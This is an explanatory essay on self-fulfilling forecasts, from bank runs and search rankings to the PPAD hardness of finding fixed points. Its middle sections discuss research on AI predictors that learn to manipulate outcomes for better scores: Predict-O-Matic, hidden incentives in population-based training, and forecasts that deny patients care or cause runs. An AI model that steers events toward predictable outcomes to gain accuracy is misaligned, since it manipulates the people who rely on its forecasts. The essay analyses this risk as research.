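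The false chart was self-fulfilling for most songs, whose false popularity or unpopularity became real over time. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the inverted chart as a whole was not a fixed point. The false information also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and it reduced the total number of downloads. People who followed the chart to songs they disliked often downloaded nothing, a loss that would not show up in a measure of the chart's accuracy.

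The experiment tested the full feedback loop, because each visitor's choice altered the chart that later visitors saw. However, it ended before the songs' popularity had settled, so it can't show what the final ranking would have been. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes a later experiment with enough participants to run each trial to convergence. The better option won every time, even though social influence had initially favoured the worse one. In the terms of the bank example, such a market behaves as if it had a single stable fixed point, and a false starting forecast delays convergence to it. This is encouraging for songs, which people can judge by listening, but depositors have no comparable way to check whether a bank would have survived without the queue.

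### Schools and search engines

Studies of deployed systems mostly measure the first link, from forecast to outcome. Wisconsin's public schools use a statewide system that predicts each pupil's chance of graduating and flags those below a cutoff as at high risk of dropping out. Perdomo and three co-authors evaluated it in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2025), using nearly a decade of records. They compared pupils just below the cutoff with otherwise similar pupils just above it, to separate the effect of the flag from the effect of being a struggling pupil.

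The system sorted pupils accurately by risk. Flagging pupils may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the evaluation could not reliably rule out zero effect. This evidence is weaker than later papers imply. Farina and Perdomo cite the data as evidence of a jump at the cutoff, but the data are only consistent with a jump and don't establish one.

Even if the jump is real, it causes less trouble than the two-sided road example suggests. Suppose pupils with forecasts at or below 80% are flagged for help, which raises their chance of graduating by five points. A pupil with a 50% chance without help has a self-consistent forecast of 55%, and a pupil with a 90% chance has a self-consistent forecast of 90%. Only pupils whose chance without help is above 75% and at most 80% have no self-consistent forecast. For a pupil at 78%, any forecast above 80% means no help and a 78%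 chance, while any forecast at or below 80% brings help and an 83% chance. The smaller the effect of the flag, the fewer such pupils there are.

Medicine provides firmer evidence of a jump, although the cutoff applies to a measurement and not to a forecast. Many hospitals give more intensive care to newborns who weigh less than 1,500 grams. Chyn, Gold and Hastings (2021) compared children in Rhode Island on either side of that cutoff and found that those just below it later scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on school tests. If a hospital used a similar cutoff for predicted risk, its response function would have the same kind of jump.

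A search engine's ranking is in effect a forecast of which results people will find useful, and it can influence what they click. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured that influence in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2024). Volunteers installed a browser extension that rearranged their search results at random, for instance by swapping the first two, and recorded what they clicked. Because the order was random, any difference in clicks between arrangements was due to position rather than quality. Across tens of thousands of clicks, position had a large effect on how many clicks a result received.

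This is the cleanest measurement of the first link in a deployed system, and other researchers could copy its design to estimate the slope of f for other kinds of forecast. It doesn't test the second link, because the extension changed what the volunteers saw but did not retrain the search engine on the clicks that followed. The study therefore doesn't show whether a wrongly promoted result would keep its place.

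In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) call the usual assumption of weak, smoothly varying influence "patently false in practice", citing the school and search studies. They later cite the hospital study as an example of an outcome that jumps at a treatment threshold. The search experiment shows that influence can be strong, and the hospital study shows that it can jump. It is still unknown how often forecasting systems in general have such effects, because few operators have allowed anyone to vary their forecasts at random.

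### Models trained on their own output

The second link raises a separate worry for generative models, which produce text or images. Their output ends up on the internet, where developers collect training data, so each model may be trained partly on what earlier models produced.

A simple case shows why some real data matter so much. Suppose that 30% of real photographs show a cat, that a model generates cats with probability p, and that a fraction s of the next model's training images come from the current one. With plenty of data, the next model generates cats with probability

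0.3(1 − s) + sp

The slope is s, so if half the images are synthetic, each round of retraining halves the model's error, and 30% is the only fixed point. If all of them are synthetic, the slope is 1 and every p is a fixed point. Retraining then no longer moves the model back toward 30%, so random errors from each finite sample accumulate until the share of cats eventually reaches 0% or 100% and stays there.

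Bertrand and co-authors proved a general version in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on their own Data* (2023). They showed that retrained models stay near the true distribution if the first model is already a good approximation and the share of real data is large enough. They also tested this on two standard image datasets, one of small pictures of objects and animals and one of human faces. When they repeatedly retrained a face generator only on its own output, the faces visibly degraded. When they used half real and half synthetic images, the faces stayed close in quality to those from a model retrained only on real images.

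The theorem and the experiments cover how a model's output affects the next model. Here the output enters the world only as copies, since nobody changes their face because of a generated picture. The real data therefore act as a fixed anchor. A bank has no such anchor once everybody reads the forecast, because every real outcome already includes the forecast's influence.

### Text about AI that shapes AI

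Language models also learn from what people write about AI, including predictions that it will deceive or harm its users. If a model picks up the behaviour described in its training text, those predictions could be partly self-fulfilling. Tice and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI behaviour.

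Adding documents about misbehaving AI to the training text made the models misbehave more often in tests, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training to turn the raw models into assistants shrank these differences but did not remove them. Since the researchers controlled the training text, the experiment is good evidence that such documents affect behaviour, at least in models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

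The experiment tests only one link in the feedback loop. The researchers chose what the documents would describe, and the models' behaviour did not influence a new set of documents. To close the loop, people or the models themselves would have to write about how the trained models behaved, and the next models would have to be trained on that writing. Until someone does this, nobody knows whether the process would amplify a small initial difference or whether models would end up behaving the same way after starting from good or bad descriptions. The models also made no forecasts about themselves that they could have gained by fulfilling, so the result is not evidence about predictors that seek fixed points.

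### Whether AI forecasts already move events

A model's forecasts can influence events only if enough people act on them. Saxena and colleagues cite a 2025 Lloyds Banking Group survey in which 56% of British adults had used AI in the past year to help manage their finances. Some systems also trade directly. In a 2025 contest called Alpha Arena, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade in real markets. Their combined $60,000 is far too little to move the price of a widely traded asset.

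Neither figure measures influence. Millions of people asking different questions and getting different answers might have almost no combined effect on prices, while a single forecast that many large investors followed could move prices a lot. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published estimate of how much an AI system's public forecasts change the events they describe. Such an estimate would need an experiment like the one with the browser extension, which randomly varied what people saw and recorded what they did.

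No study has shown a model choosing one fixed point over another because its training rewarded that choice. The asset market comes closest, because it allows many self-consistent price paths. The price stays at 60 if everyone expects it to, but its distance from 60 can also grow by 5% per period if everyone expects that, at least until the cap takes effect. Gemini-3-Flash stayed on the constant path. In four of the five models that formed bubbles, most of the bubbles grew faster than 5%, so those models were making forecasting errors rather than selecting a different fixed point.

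The payments in that market also gave participants no reason to prefer one path, because they depended only on the size of the error. A correct forecast earned 1,300 points on every path. The bank-run theory predicts a preference only when the score rewards some correct forecasts more than others. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of a model with live rewards, one under G = p² and the other under G = (1 − p)². Each copy would have sole control of the published forecast in a simulated bank with known fixed points at 10% and 90%. The theory predicts that one copy will learn to cause runs and the other to prevent them. David Krueger and co-authors have tested whether training leads a model to exploit its influence, but not which of several self-consistent forecasts training would then favour.

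## When a predictor would search for self-consistent forecasts, and what harm could follow

Repeated training needs many rounds of forecasts and reactions to reach a fixed point. A predictor that could model depositors' reactions accurately enough could skip those rounds by calculating the response to every possible forecast and finding the fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, worry that very capable predictors will do this and then pick the fixed point with the best score. Hudson traces the worry to a 2017 paper on oracle AI by Armstrong and O'Rorke.

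### From prediction to steering

*Predictors as Agents*, a 2019 post on the online forum LessWrong, gives a compact version of the argument. Developers train a model to predict what a camera in an AI laboratory will record, and the laboratory's staff consult it about hiring and research plans. The argument then has four steps:

1. The predictions affect what the camera records, because the staff act on them.
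2. A capable enough model learns this, so its picture of the laboratory includes its own predictions.
3. To be accurate, it must output a prediction that is still true after the staff have seen it.
4. Several predictions usually pass that test, and some score better than others. The model outputs the one that scores best.

In the post's example, two colleagues, Alice and Bob, suspect each other of plotting, and Bob checks what the model predicts about Alice. If it predicts she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts she will support him, he makes peace and she supports him. Both predictions are self-consistent, and according to the post, the model would probably output whichever future is simpler to predict. Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) turned the same worry into a story about a general-purpose prediction machine, whose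 name later posts borrowed.

Steps 3 and 4 are harder to combine than the list suggests. A model that only maximises its score will usually pass over every fixed point and overshoot, as the bank predictor did when it printed 100%. If a model gives only self-consistent forecasts, something other than score maximisation must make it do so, and that might not also make it rank those forecasts by score. Either kind of model could still steer events, but in different ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

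The argument in *Predictors as Agents* was later withdrawn. Suppose the model generates its predictions at random, choosing future A 70% of the time and future B 30% of the time, and each prediction makes itself true. Then 70% of the new training data show A, and a model that learns to match its data stays at 70%. This holds even if B is much easier to predict in detail, because learning the details of B better doesn't make the model choose B more often. The shares may drift, and futures that the model finds simpler to learn may get more weight, but nothing pushes the model towards the better score.

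That reply assumes that both predictions fulfil themselves equally reliably. Vanessa Kosoy worked through a case where they don't, in a comment on John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), a response to Demski's story. In her case, B always follows when the model predicts B, but when it predicts A, A follows 99% of the time and B follows otherwise. If the model predicts A 70% of the time, A happens in only 69.3% of cases. If developers retrain it on each round's results, it predicts A about 9% of the time after 200 rounds, and eventually almost never. So a small difference in reliability can shift a model towards the more predictable future without any part of the model comparing scores.

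### Four routes from training to influence

Ordinary gradient training leaves out the influence term, but Hudson lists four ways a model could still come to exploit its influence.

One way a predictor could come to seek self-consistent forecasts is through learned search. The model might consider several possible predictions, estimate the score of each and output the best. Developers could build this in, or training could produce it because searching is a good way to solve hard problems. The model would then compare predictions internally, and a stop-gradient in the training code would not affect that comparison.

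Another possible cause is selection by something other than gradient descent, such as developers keeping the best of many models. Competition between companies can have the same effect if customers buy from the one with the best forecasting record. Hudson also lists training methods that do not use gradients. An algorithm that makes random changes to a model and keeps whatever improves the model's score never treats the outcome as fixed.

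The remaining route is generalisation from historical data, which matters most for language models because they learn mainly from existing text. Such training never rewards a model for steering outcomes. But *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out that it doesn't discourage the model from considering its own influence either, because the data contain no case where its prediction should have changed the outcome but didn't. When people start acting on the model's forecasts, its behaviour depends on how it generalises from its training. The training text does include examples of people reasoning about the effects of their own predictions.

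Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible, and potentially dangerous, that models will generally try to maximise their accuracy, but they don't assume it. *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* describes how a system trained to fill in hidden parts of a file might start giving manipulative answers once it interacts with people, and labels this reasoning as brainstorming. The case that learned search or generalisation could lead to fixed-point seeking rests on arguments like these. Selection between models is the route with the most direct experimental support.

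### Hidden incentives in small experiments

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether changing the training method alone could make a model exploit its influence. They call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, and *hidden* if the training method would not lead a model to that behaviour, no matter how capable the model is or how long it trains. By these definitions, the newspaper's incentive to cause runs is always present, and a stop-gradient hides it.

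The first test is a prediction problem with a loophole. In each round the model predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the honest prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Using the loophole adds about 0.25 to the average squared error on the second number and removes all of the error on the first. It therefore reduces total error whenever the first number's variance is above 0.25, but training favours it only if some part of the training process takes later rounds into account.

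Models trained with gradient descent alone passed the test, as their predictions for the second number stayed low. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a standard method for tuning models. It trains many copies at once and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. With large populations, the models often learned to use the loophole, even though the rule for scoring predictions had not changed. A copy that happened to predict a high second number did better later, so it was kept and copied.

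The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Its score in each round is one point higher if it cooperated in the last round and half a point lower if it cooperates now. A program that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained the programs to consider only the current round, where defecting always scores half a point more. Again the basic method passed and population-based training often failed, with more failures in larger populations and at shorter intervals.

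Q-learning, which uses no population and estimates the average reward of each action, also failed. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The program tended to repeat its last move, so it usually cooperated just after a round in which it had cooperated, when rewards were higher. It therefore overestimated the benefit of cooperating. This resembles the evidential reasoning that Greaves examined, in which an action gets credit for circumstances that tend to accompany it but that it doesn't cause.

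Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that predicts which articles users will click. Seeing an article on a topic increases a user's interest in that topic, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. The service can therefore become more accurate by changing its audience. Over 20 trials, population-based training reached high accuracy sooner than gradient descent alone, and it changed users' interests faster and by more. The extra change appeared only in models that were more than 60% accurate. Less accurate models caused less change than gradient descent alone, which suggests that a model has to be fairly accurate before selection can favour its influence on users.

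These experiments show that a developer can introduce the problem without changing the scoring rule. But the models were tiny. In the first test, the model was just two adjustable numbers and could not reason, so the search took place in the training procedure around it. Krueger and colleagues also built the influence into every environment by hand, so the results don't indicate how often real predictors have influence worth exploiting.

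### Whether a predictor knows about itself

Step 2 of the argument assumes that a capable model will recognise its own predictions in its picture of the world. Maxwell doubted this. A machine-learning system processes data about itself like any other data, so a Predict-O-Matic might represent a machine that makes accurate predictions without giving that machine any special role. Maxwell called such a system a *dualist*, after philosophers who hold that the mind is separate from the physical world.

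Maxwell also argued that a predictor can't use its own prediction as an input, because it hasn't made the prediction yet. A stock analyst who believes a share is overpriced may realise that publishing this view would bring the price down, and may then look for something to write that would still be true after publication. This is an extra check, which the analyst makes to avoid looking foolish. A program that takes in data and produces a forecast has no such check unless something adds one.

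Evan Hubinger, first author of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, replied that training might add it. If the data contain enough information about the predictor that it has to model itself, it holds the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes predictions and once in its description of that machinery. Training tends to favour simpler models, and a model that uses one set of machinery for both purposes is simpler. Maxwell answered that a system could merge the two only if it recognised them as the same thing, and that being good at predicting does not by itself make a system good at recognising its own workings. They did not resolve the disagreement.

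Maxwell and Lukas Finnveden disagreed because they had different kinds of training in mind. Finnveden was thinking of a model that makes live forecasts and learns from the outcomes, so that training favours versions that allow for their own influence. Maxwell was thinking of one that learns from a fixed set of past cases, and regarded live training as closer to reinforcement learning. They agreed that a model trained only on past cases would probably stay dualist.

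Self-awareness may matter less than the exchange first suggested. Maxwell had offered $100 for a convincing account of how a dualist machine could go wrong, and a commenter called Bunthut won it with this example. Suppose the machine believes, for whatever reason, that "the metal box on your desk" makes self-fulfilling prophecies that maximise the number of paperclips. You ask it how likely your digital records are to survive for a century. Their survival depends on how well you look after them, which depends on what the box tells you. The machine works out which answers would be self-fulfilling and reports the lowest one, since people who distrust their digital records use more paper. The answer then comes true, which confirms the machine's belief about the box, even if the machine doesn't know that it is the box.

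Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, adds other ways this could happen. A machine that treats some predictor as always right, whether itself or a competitor's product, might revise its account of the future until that predictor's forecast and the outcome agree. Or it might simulate itself, with each simulation containing a cruder one, until the crudest uses some default. Hubinger and colleagues likewise suggest that a model might follow the recursion only to a limited depth.

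In the bank example, each layer of such a stack has the same effect as one round of retraining. If the crudest copy assumes that the paper prints 55%, a stack of five layers stops at 45.4%, which is wrong, because printing it makes the chance of a run about 42%. A deep enough stack reaches the same fixed point as repeated retraining, but in a single calculation. Which fixed point it reaches depends on the crudest copy's default assumption, not on the score.

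Part of this debate is less pressing for today's language models, because users can tell them that people will act on their forecasts. Saxena and colleagues did so in the asset-market experiments, where the instructions explained that a higher forecast would lead the forecaster's pension fund to buy more. A model with those instructions doesn't have to discover its influence unaided, but experiments are needed to show how it uses the information.

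### What tests of language models have found

To find a fixed point, a predictor must estimate how people will respond to its forecast. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests a related ability by asking ten language models to predict the effects of changes to a simulated contact centre. The models' forecasts were far better than assuming that nothing would change, and their ranking on this task closely matched their ranking at predicting the effects of 33 real organisational changes. Publishing a forecast is an intervention too, so some current models may already have much of the skill needed to find fixed points. However, the benchmark doesn't test cases where the outcome depends on the model's own forecast.

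The laboratory markets come closer. In the experiments by Saxena and colleagues, Gemini-3-Flash sometimes referred to the equation that turned forecasts into prices, even though the equation wasn't in its instructions, so the model could connect forecasts with prices. But a forecast moved today's price and was rewarded according to tomorrow's, so a forecaster could not make its forecast come true simply by submitting it.

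In the simpler market that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used, each forecast was only one of six that affected the price it was judged against. Suppose the other five forecasters all forecast 70. Under positive feedback, a forecaster that ignores its own influence would forecast about 69.5, and one that allows for it would forecast about 69.4. The random noise in the price is several times larger than that difference. Under negative feedback, the two forecasts would be about 50.5 and 53.1, a gap that researchers could detect. They would still need to separate it from ordinary errors, because the models didn't know the formula that set the price.

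A clearer test would give one model sole control of a forecast and tell it exactly how people respond. On the concert road, where announcing a forecast of p makes the chance of a jam 0.9 − 0.5p, a model that ignored its influence might announce 90%, the chance when drivers have no warning. A model that sought a fixed point would announce 60%, and one that maximised the quadratic score would announce 57.5%. The bank whose only fixed point is 20% would separate the last two models more clearly, because the best-scoring forecast there is 100%.

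Researchers have observed selection between small models exploiting an influence that gradient descent ignored, and language models adapting to one another's forecasts. So far, only argument supports the claim that a capable predictor would search for fixed points as part of its own reasoning and choose among them by score. The harms described below depend on the same argument, except where repeated training or accident would also cause them.

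### Predictable worlds and bad ones

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that predicts share prices a year ahead. Investors trade on its forecasts, and the model accounts for this. It predicts that the market will fall, investors sell, and the market falls. The forecast is accurate, but a forecast of a stable market might have been accurate too.

Such a forecast can still fail after the price falls. If investors oversell, others may buy the cheap shares, and the price could recover before the year ends. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, considers how likely an influential market oracle's predictions are to defeat themselves in this way. For the forecast to be self-consistent, the fall has to last, for example because companies can no longer raise money and become less valuable.

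Hubinger and colleagues expect a score-seeking model to favour futures that are both stable and *overdetermined*, meaning that many separate causes lead to the same result, because these are the easiest to predict. They argue that highly predictable worlds are not usually good ones. Their starkest example is that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. Similarly, a bankrupt company's shares are easy to predict because they stay worthless. But shares also become predictable when a buyer has agreed to pay a fixed price for the whole company, which may suit everyone. The model's score doesn't depend on whether the predictable outcome is good or bad, so nothing in the training steers the model away from bankruptcy if that is the easier result to bring about.

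People may refuse to act on a forecast of disaster, which would stop it from coming true and so remove some bad fixed points. But the remaining forecasts only have to look good to their readers. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this gives a score-seeking model a reason to search for predictable futures that seem attractive. People are poor judges of the distant future, which may be complicated and unfamiliar, so an attractive description is weak evidence that the outcome is good.

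Some bad forecasts come true even though everyone can see that they are bad. Suppose a depositor would lose £2,000 if the bank failed, but can pay a £400 penalty to withdraw early. If the paper prints a 10% chance of failure, staying has an expected cost of £200, so the depositor stays. If it prints 90%, the expected cost is £1,800, so the depositor withdraws. All the depositors would be better off if nobody withdrew, but none of them can make that happen alone. The same holds in a falling stock market, where each investor does better by selling before the others.

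A predictor can also cause harm where no fixed point exists, and *Underspecification of Oracle AI* stresses this danger too. In Hudson's example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of death is 90% without that care and 20% with it. As with the drivers who share one threshold, no forecast is self-consistent. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, the highest that does not trigger extra care. Its expected quadratic score is 0.74. A forecast of 71% would score only about 0.16, but most of these patients would survive because they would get the extra care. Repeated training would instead make the forecasts swing back and forth across the threshold, so some of the patients would get extra care.

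### How far a self-consistent forecast can be from the default

The harms described so far come from a predictor choosing badly among several self-consistent forecasts. *Self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad* (Stuart Armstrong, 2019) shows that the result can be just as bad when there is only one. In its example, a donor has written your charity a cheque for £1,000,000, but asks you to predict the size of the gift before you receive it. The donor will then rewrite the cheque for £1 less than you predict, with a minimum of zero. The only accurate prediction is zero, and the charity gets nothing. If the donor instead adds £1 to your prediction, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000.

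In both cases the prediction is far from £1,000,000, the amount the donor would have given without a prediction. That amount doesn't affect the result. Accepting less precise predictions doesn't help either. If any prediction within £1 of the gift counts as accurate, every amount from zero to £2,000,000 qualifies, so accuracy no longer favours any of them over the others.

The argument depends on the donor's reaction having a slope of exactly 1, so that each extra pound in the prediction adds a pound to the gift. Announcing the original £1,000,000 changes the gift by only £1. If the reaction had a Lipschitz constant L below 1, the triangle inequality used earlier to bound the predictor's error would also put the fixed point within 1/(1 − L) pounds of £1,000,000. That is £2 for L = 0.5 and £100 for L = 0.99, and the bound grows without limit as L approaches 1. An accurate forecast can therefore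 be arbitrarily far from the default outcome only when people's reactions are about as large as the changes in the forecast, or larger.

Armstrong accepts that few donors behave like this and that most predictions change behaviour only a little. A prediction can have a larger effect when it gives people a new idea. Suppose a company is worth $1 million and makes a profit of $100,000 a year, and its owner asks a trusted AI to predict next year's profit. If the AI predicts zero, the owner may conclude that some disaster is coming and close the company, which makes the prediction true. If it predicts $10 million, the owner may look for a project within the company that could possibly earn that much, and put everything into it. In a stranger example, the digits of the predicted profit, read in pairs as letters, spell "SUPERINT". This gives the owner the idea of building a superintelligence, which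 then makes sure the company earns exactly that profit.

That last case requires a reader who decodes the number and can act on it, so it is better evidence of how many outputs could be self-fulfilling than of what a predictor would do. Armstrong says such outcomes can occur only if the exotic prediction is at least as self-confirming as the ordinary ones and the AI is able to find it. A commenter on the post objected that a simple predictor could never find one, because nothing like it appears in the past data. Armstrong replied that a predictor might learn gradually. As people adjusted slightly to ordinary forecasts, the predictor would come to favour the ones that fulfil themselves best and gain experience of how people respond. This requires training on live outcomes, and it would produce milder cases first, which operators could look for.

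### Reached by accident or chosen for its score

A run is equally bad for depositors whether the predictor chose the 90% forecast or found it by accident, but the difference matters for preventing the next run. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, locates the danger in the choice. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors will also read the answer. Any of three forecasts, 10%, 80% or 90%, would come true if announced. Heitzig doesn't regard the oracle's influence as a fault, because people consult an oracle in order to be influenced by its answer. But the question gives the oracle no grounds for preferring one of the three forecasts, and it could learn to steer the outcome through whatever rule it uses to choose.

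The boundary between accident and choice is not always sharp. In a comment on Maxwell's post, Demski describes someone who often does whatever the Predict-O-Matic says they will do. At first the machine predicts this person as it would anyone else. Its predictions make the person's behaviour more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. The predictions that work best as suggestions persist. The machine and the person together find a fixed point, even though no part of the machine searches for one. If the machine then learns to anticipate this process, it can predict the end point directly, and part of the search then takes place inside the machine.

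A newspaper that relies only on repeated training could keep its bank safe by starting with a forecast well below 60%, but a low starting point would not protect the bank from a predictor that ranks fixed points by score. Making that predictor more capable would not help either, because a better model of the depositors would only make it more certain that the forecast would come true.

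## How hard it is to compute an exact fixed point

A predictor can rank fixed points by score only if it can find them. This is easy in the bank case, because a computer can use *bisection*, which repeatedly halves a range of forecasts that must contain a fixed point.

Bisection starts by testing a forecast of 50%. The bank-run function gives f(0.5) = 0.476, so 50% is too high. A forecast of 0% can't be too high, so f must have a fixed point between 0% and 50%. A forecast of 25% produces about 19.9%, so it is also too high, as is 12.5%. But 6.25% produces about 8.8%, so it is too low, and a fixed point lies between 6.25% and 12.5%. Further halving closes in on 10%. After 20 evaluations, the remaining range is less than one millionth wide.

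Bisection needs only a continuous f. It finds the fixed point at 60% just as quickly on the steep concert road, where repeated retraining ended up alternating between 0% and 100%. It can also find the bank's middle fixed point, which training almost never reaches. The bank-run graph is below the diagonal at 40% and above it at 70%, so bisection between those two forecasts converges to 60%.

This assumes that the computer has a model of the depositors and can calculate f(p) for any p. A newspaper that had to measure f(p) by printing the same forecast every day would need about 2,500 days to estimate one probability near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point.

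### Many linked questions

Suppose the paper prints a forecast for each of d banks, and depositors read all of them. The forecast is now a list of d probabilities, or a point in a d-dimensional cube (a square for two banks, an ordinary cube for three). If the depositors' responses are continuous, Brouwer's theorem still guarantees that a self-consistent list exists.

Bisection fails here because the direction of an error no longer shows where a fixed point lies. Suppose that when bank B looks shaky, its savers move their money to bank A, which makes a run on A less likely. When A looks shaky, B's depositors take fright too. If the paper prints a for bank A and b for bank B, the true probabilities are

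f_A = 0.8 − 0.5b

f_B = 0.68 + 0.3a

Printing 50% for both banks produces 55% at A and 83% at B, so both forecasts are too low. With a single bank, a forecast that was too low would prove that a higher fixed point exists. Here the only fixed point is 40% for A and 80% for B, so reaching it requires lowering the forecast for A.

A method would have to check the responses all along the line between the two halves of the square to be sure that one half contains a fixed point. With three banks, the boundary is a square, and with d banks it has d − 1 dimensions and about (1/ε)^(d−1) points to check at a precision of ε. *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation* (Attias, Dagan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best general method for the cube needs on the order of this many evaluations, and that no method can do much better.

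A method that fixes all its evaluations in advance needs about (1/ε)^d of them, by a formula in *The Query Complexity of Local Search and Brouwer in Rounds* (2021). Choosing each evaluation based on the results of earlier ones lowers this only to about (1/ε)^(d−1). For ten banks and a precision of one percentage point, the number falls from about 10^20 to about 10^18. The same bounds apply to randomised methods.

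Michael Hirsch, Christos Papadimitriou and Stephen Vavasis proved the original lower bound in 1989. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, state it as follows. With three or more questions, any method that finds a forecast within ε of its own result needs, in the worst case, at least

c((1/ε − 10)L)^(d−2)

evaluations. Here c is a fixed constant, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the gap f(p) − p rather than of f itself. If ε is one percentage point and L is 1, the number raised to the power d − 2 is 90, so each extra bank multiplies the bound by 90. The table leaves out the constant c and assumes a computer that makes a billion evaluations per second.

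| Number of banks | Evaluations needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | under a microsecond |
| 10 | 4.3 × 10^15 | 50 days |
| 20 | 1.5 × 10^35 | 5 × 10^18 years |

The response functions behind this bound contain a long, winding path through the cube. Each forecast on the path leads to a result slightly further along it, and forecast and result agree only at the end. Evaluating the function at a point off the path reveals little except that the path doesn't pass through it. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (Aviad Rubinstein, 2014) adapts the construction so that the Lipschitz constant stays fixed and the gap between forecast and result is larger than some fixed size everywhere except at the end of the path. Accepting an approximate fixed point therefore doesn't always make the search easier.

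### A solution that must exist but is hard to reach

The 1989 bound covers methods that can only evaluate f. A predictor with a formula or program for f could look for shortcuts, such as using algebra to solve the two-bank equations. To study how much such shortcuts can help, computer scientists use a class of problems called PPAD, which Papadimitriou introduced in 1994. In every PPAD problem, a simple argument guarantees that a solution exists, but finding the solution by following that argument may take an enormous number of steps.

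The argument for fixed points is easiest to see with a forecast over three outcomes: no run, a run that the bank survives, and a failure. The possible forecasts fill a triangle. Cut it into tiny triangles, and label each of their corners with an outcome that the forecast there considers possible and does not understate. There is always such an outcome, because the forecast and the resulting probabilities both add up to one. The argument then goes like this:

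1. Treat each tiny triangle as a room. Any side with "no run" at one end and "survived run" at the other is a door.
2. On the outer edge between a certain "no run" and a certain "survived run", the label "failure" never appears, because the forecast gives it no probability. The labels begin with "no run" and end with "survived run", so they switch an odd number of times. The edge therefore has an odd number of doors, and the other two outer edges have none.
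3. Walk in through one of these doors. If the room's third corner has one of the same two labels, the room has exactly one other door, so leave through it. If the third corner says "failure", there is no other door and the walk ends.
4. A walk never enters the same room twice, so it either ends in a room with all three labels or comes back out through the outer edge. Walks that come back out use up the outer doors in pairs. Since the number of doors is odd, at least one walk must end inside.

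For each of the three outcomes, the final room has a corner where the forecast probability is not too low. The corners are so close together that none of the three probabilities can be much too low anywhere in the room. Since the errors add up to zero, none can be much too high either, so the forecast there is nearly correct for all three outcomes.

The same argument works for any number of outcomes, but the number of rooms grows exponentially and the walk may pass through a large share of them. In the general version, called the *end-of-the-line* problem, a short program describes a huge network by giving the nodes before and after any node you name. Given one node where a line starts, you have to find another end. If the names are 100 bits long, there can be about 10^30 nodes. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient method for it would also solve the end-of-the-line problem efficiently,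 where "efficient" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

Nobody has proved that PPAD-hard problems cannot be solved efficiently. Such a proof would also show that P does not equal NP, which is still an open question, because a proposed solution to a PPAD problem is quick to check, and if P equalled NP it would also be quick to find. OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, and Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, remarks that none of them brings the P versus NP question closer to an answer.

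The evidence that PPAD is hard comes mostly from cryptography. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) lists more than a decade of results in which researchers built PPAD problems out of cryptographic ones. An efficient general method for PPAD would refute the assumptions behind all of these constructions, including some about lattices, which are grids of points used in several newer encryption schemes. Because the assumptions are quite varied, the others would still provide evidence if one failed.

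A related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, limits how fast any algorithm can solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released preprints that report faster algorithms than it allows. But Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the corresponding hypothesis for PPAD already allows speedups of that size, so these results don't contradict it.

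### Just past the point where retraining converges

Repeated retraining converges when the feedback strength ρ is below 1 and can fail when ρ is 1 or above. Anagnostides and colleagues asked whether stable models are hard to find by any method or only by retraining. They call a model ε-stable if its loss is within ε of the lowest possible on the data the model brings about. In January 2026 they proved that, for any small enough ε, finding an ε-stable model is PPAD-hard once ρ may exceed 1 by an amount proportional to ε.

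Their proof for fixed points starts with any response function T whose fixed points are hard to find. It then imagines a public that mostly bears out whatever the forecaster announces, and follows T only slightly:

g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x)

Here x is the forecast and λ is a small positive number. Subtracting x from both sides gives

g(x) − x = λ(T(x) − x)

So g and T have exactly the same fixed points, but every gap under g is only λ times as large as under T.

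Suppose T has a Lipschitz constant of 3, and finding a forecast with a gap below 0.1 under T is hard. With λ = 0.01, the Lipschitz constant of g, ρ, is at most 0.99 + 0.03 = 1.02. Any forecast with a gap below 0.001 under g has a gap below 0.1 under T, so finding one is also hard, even though ρ is close to 1. In general, for target gaps of ε under g and ε′ under T, λ is ε/ε′ and ρ is at most 1 + (ε/ε′)L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of T.

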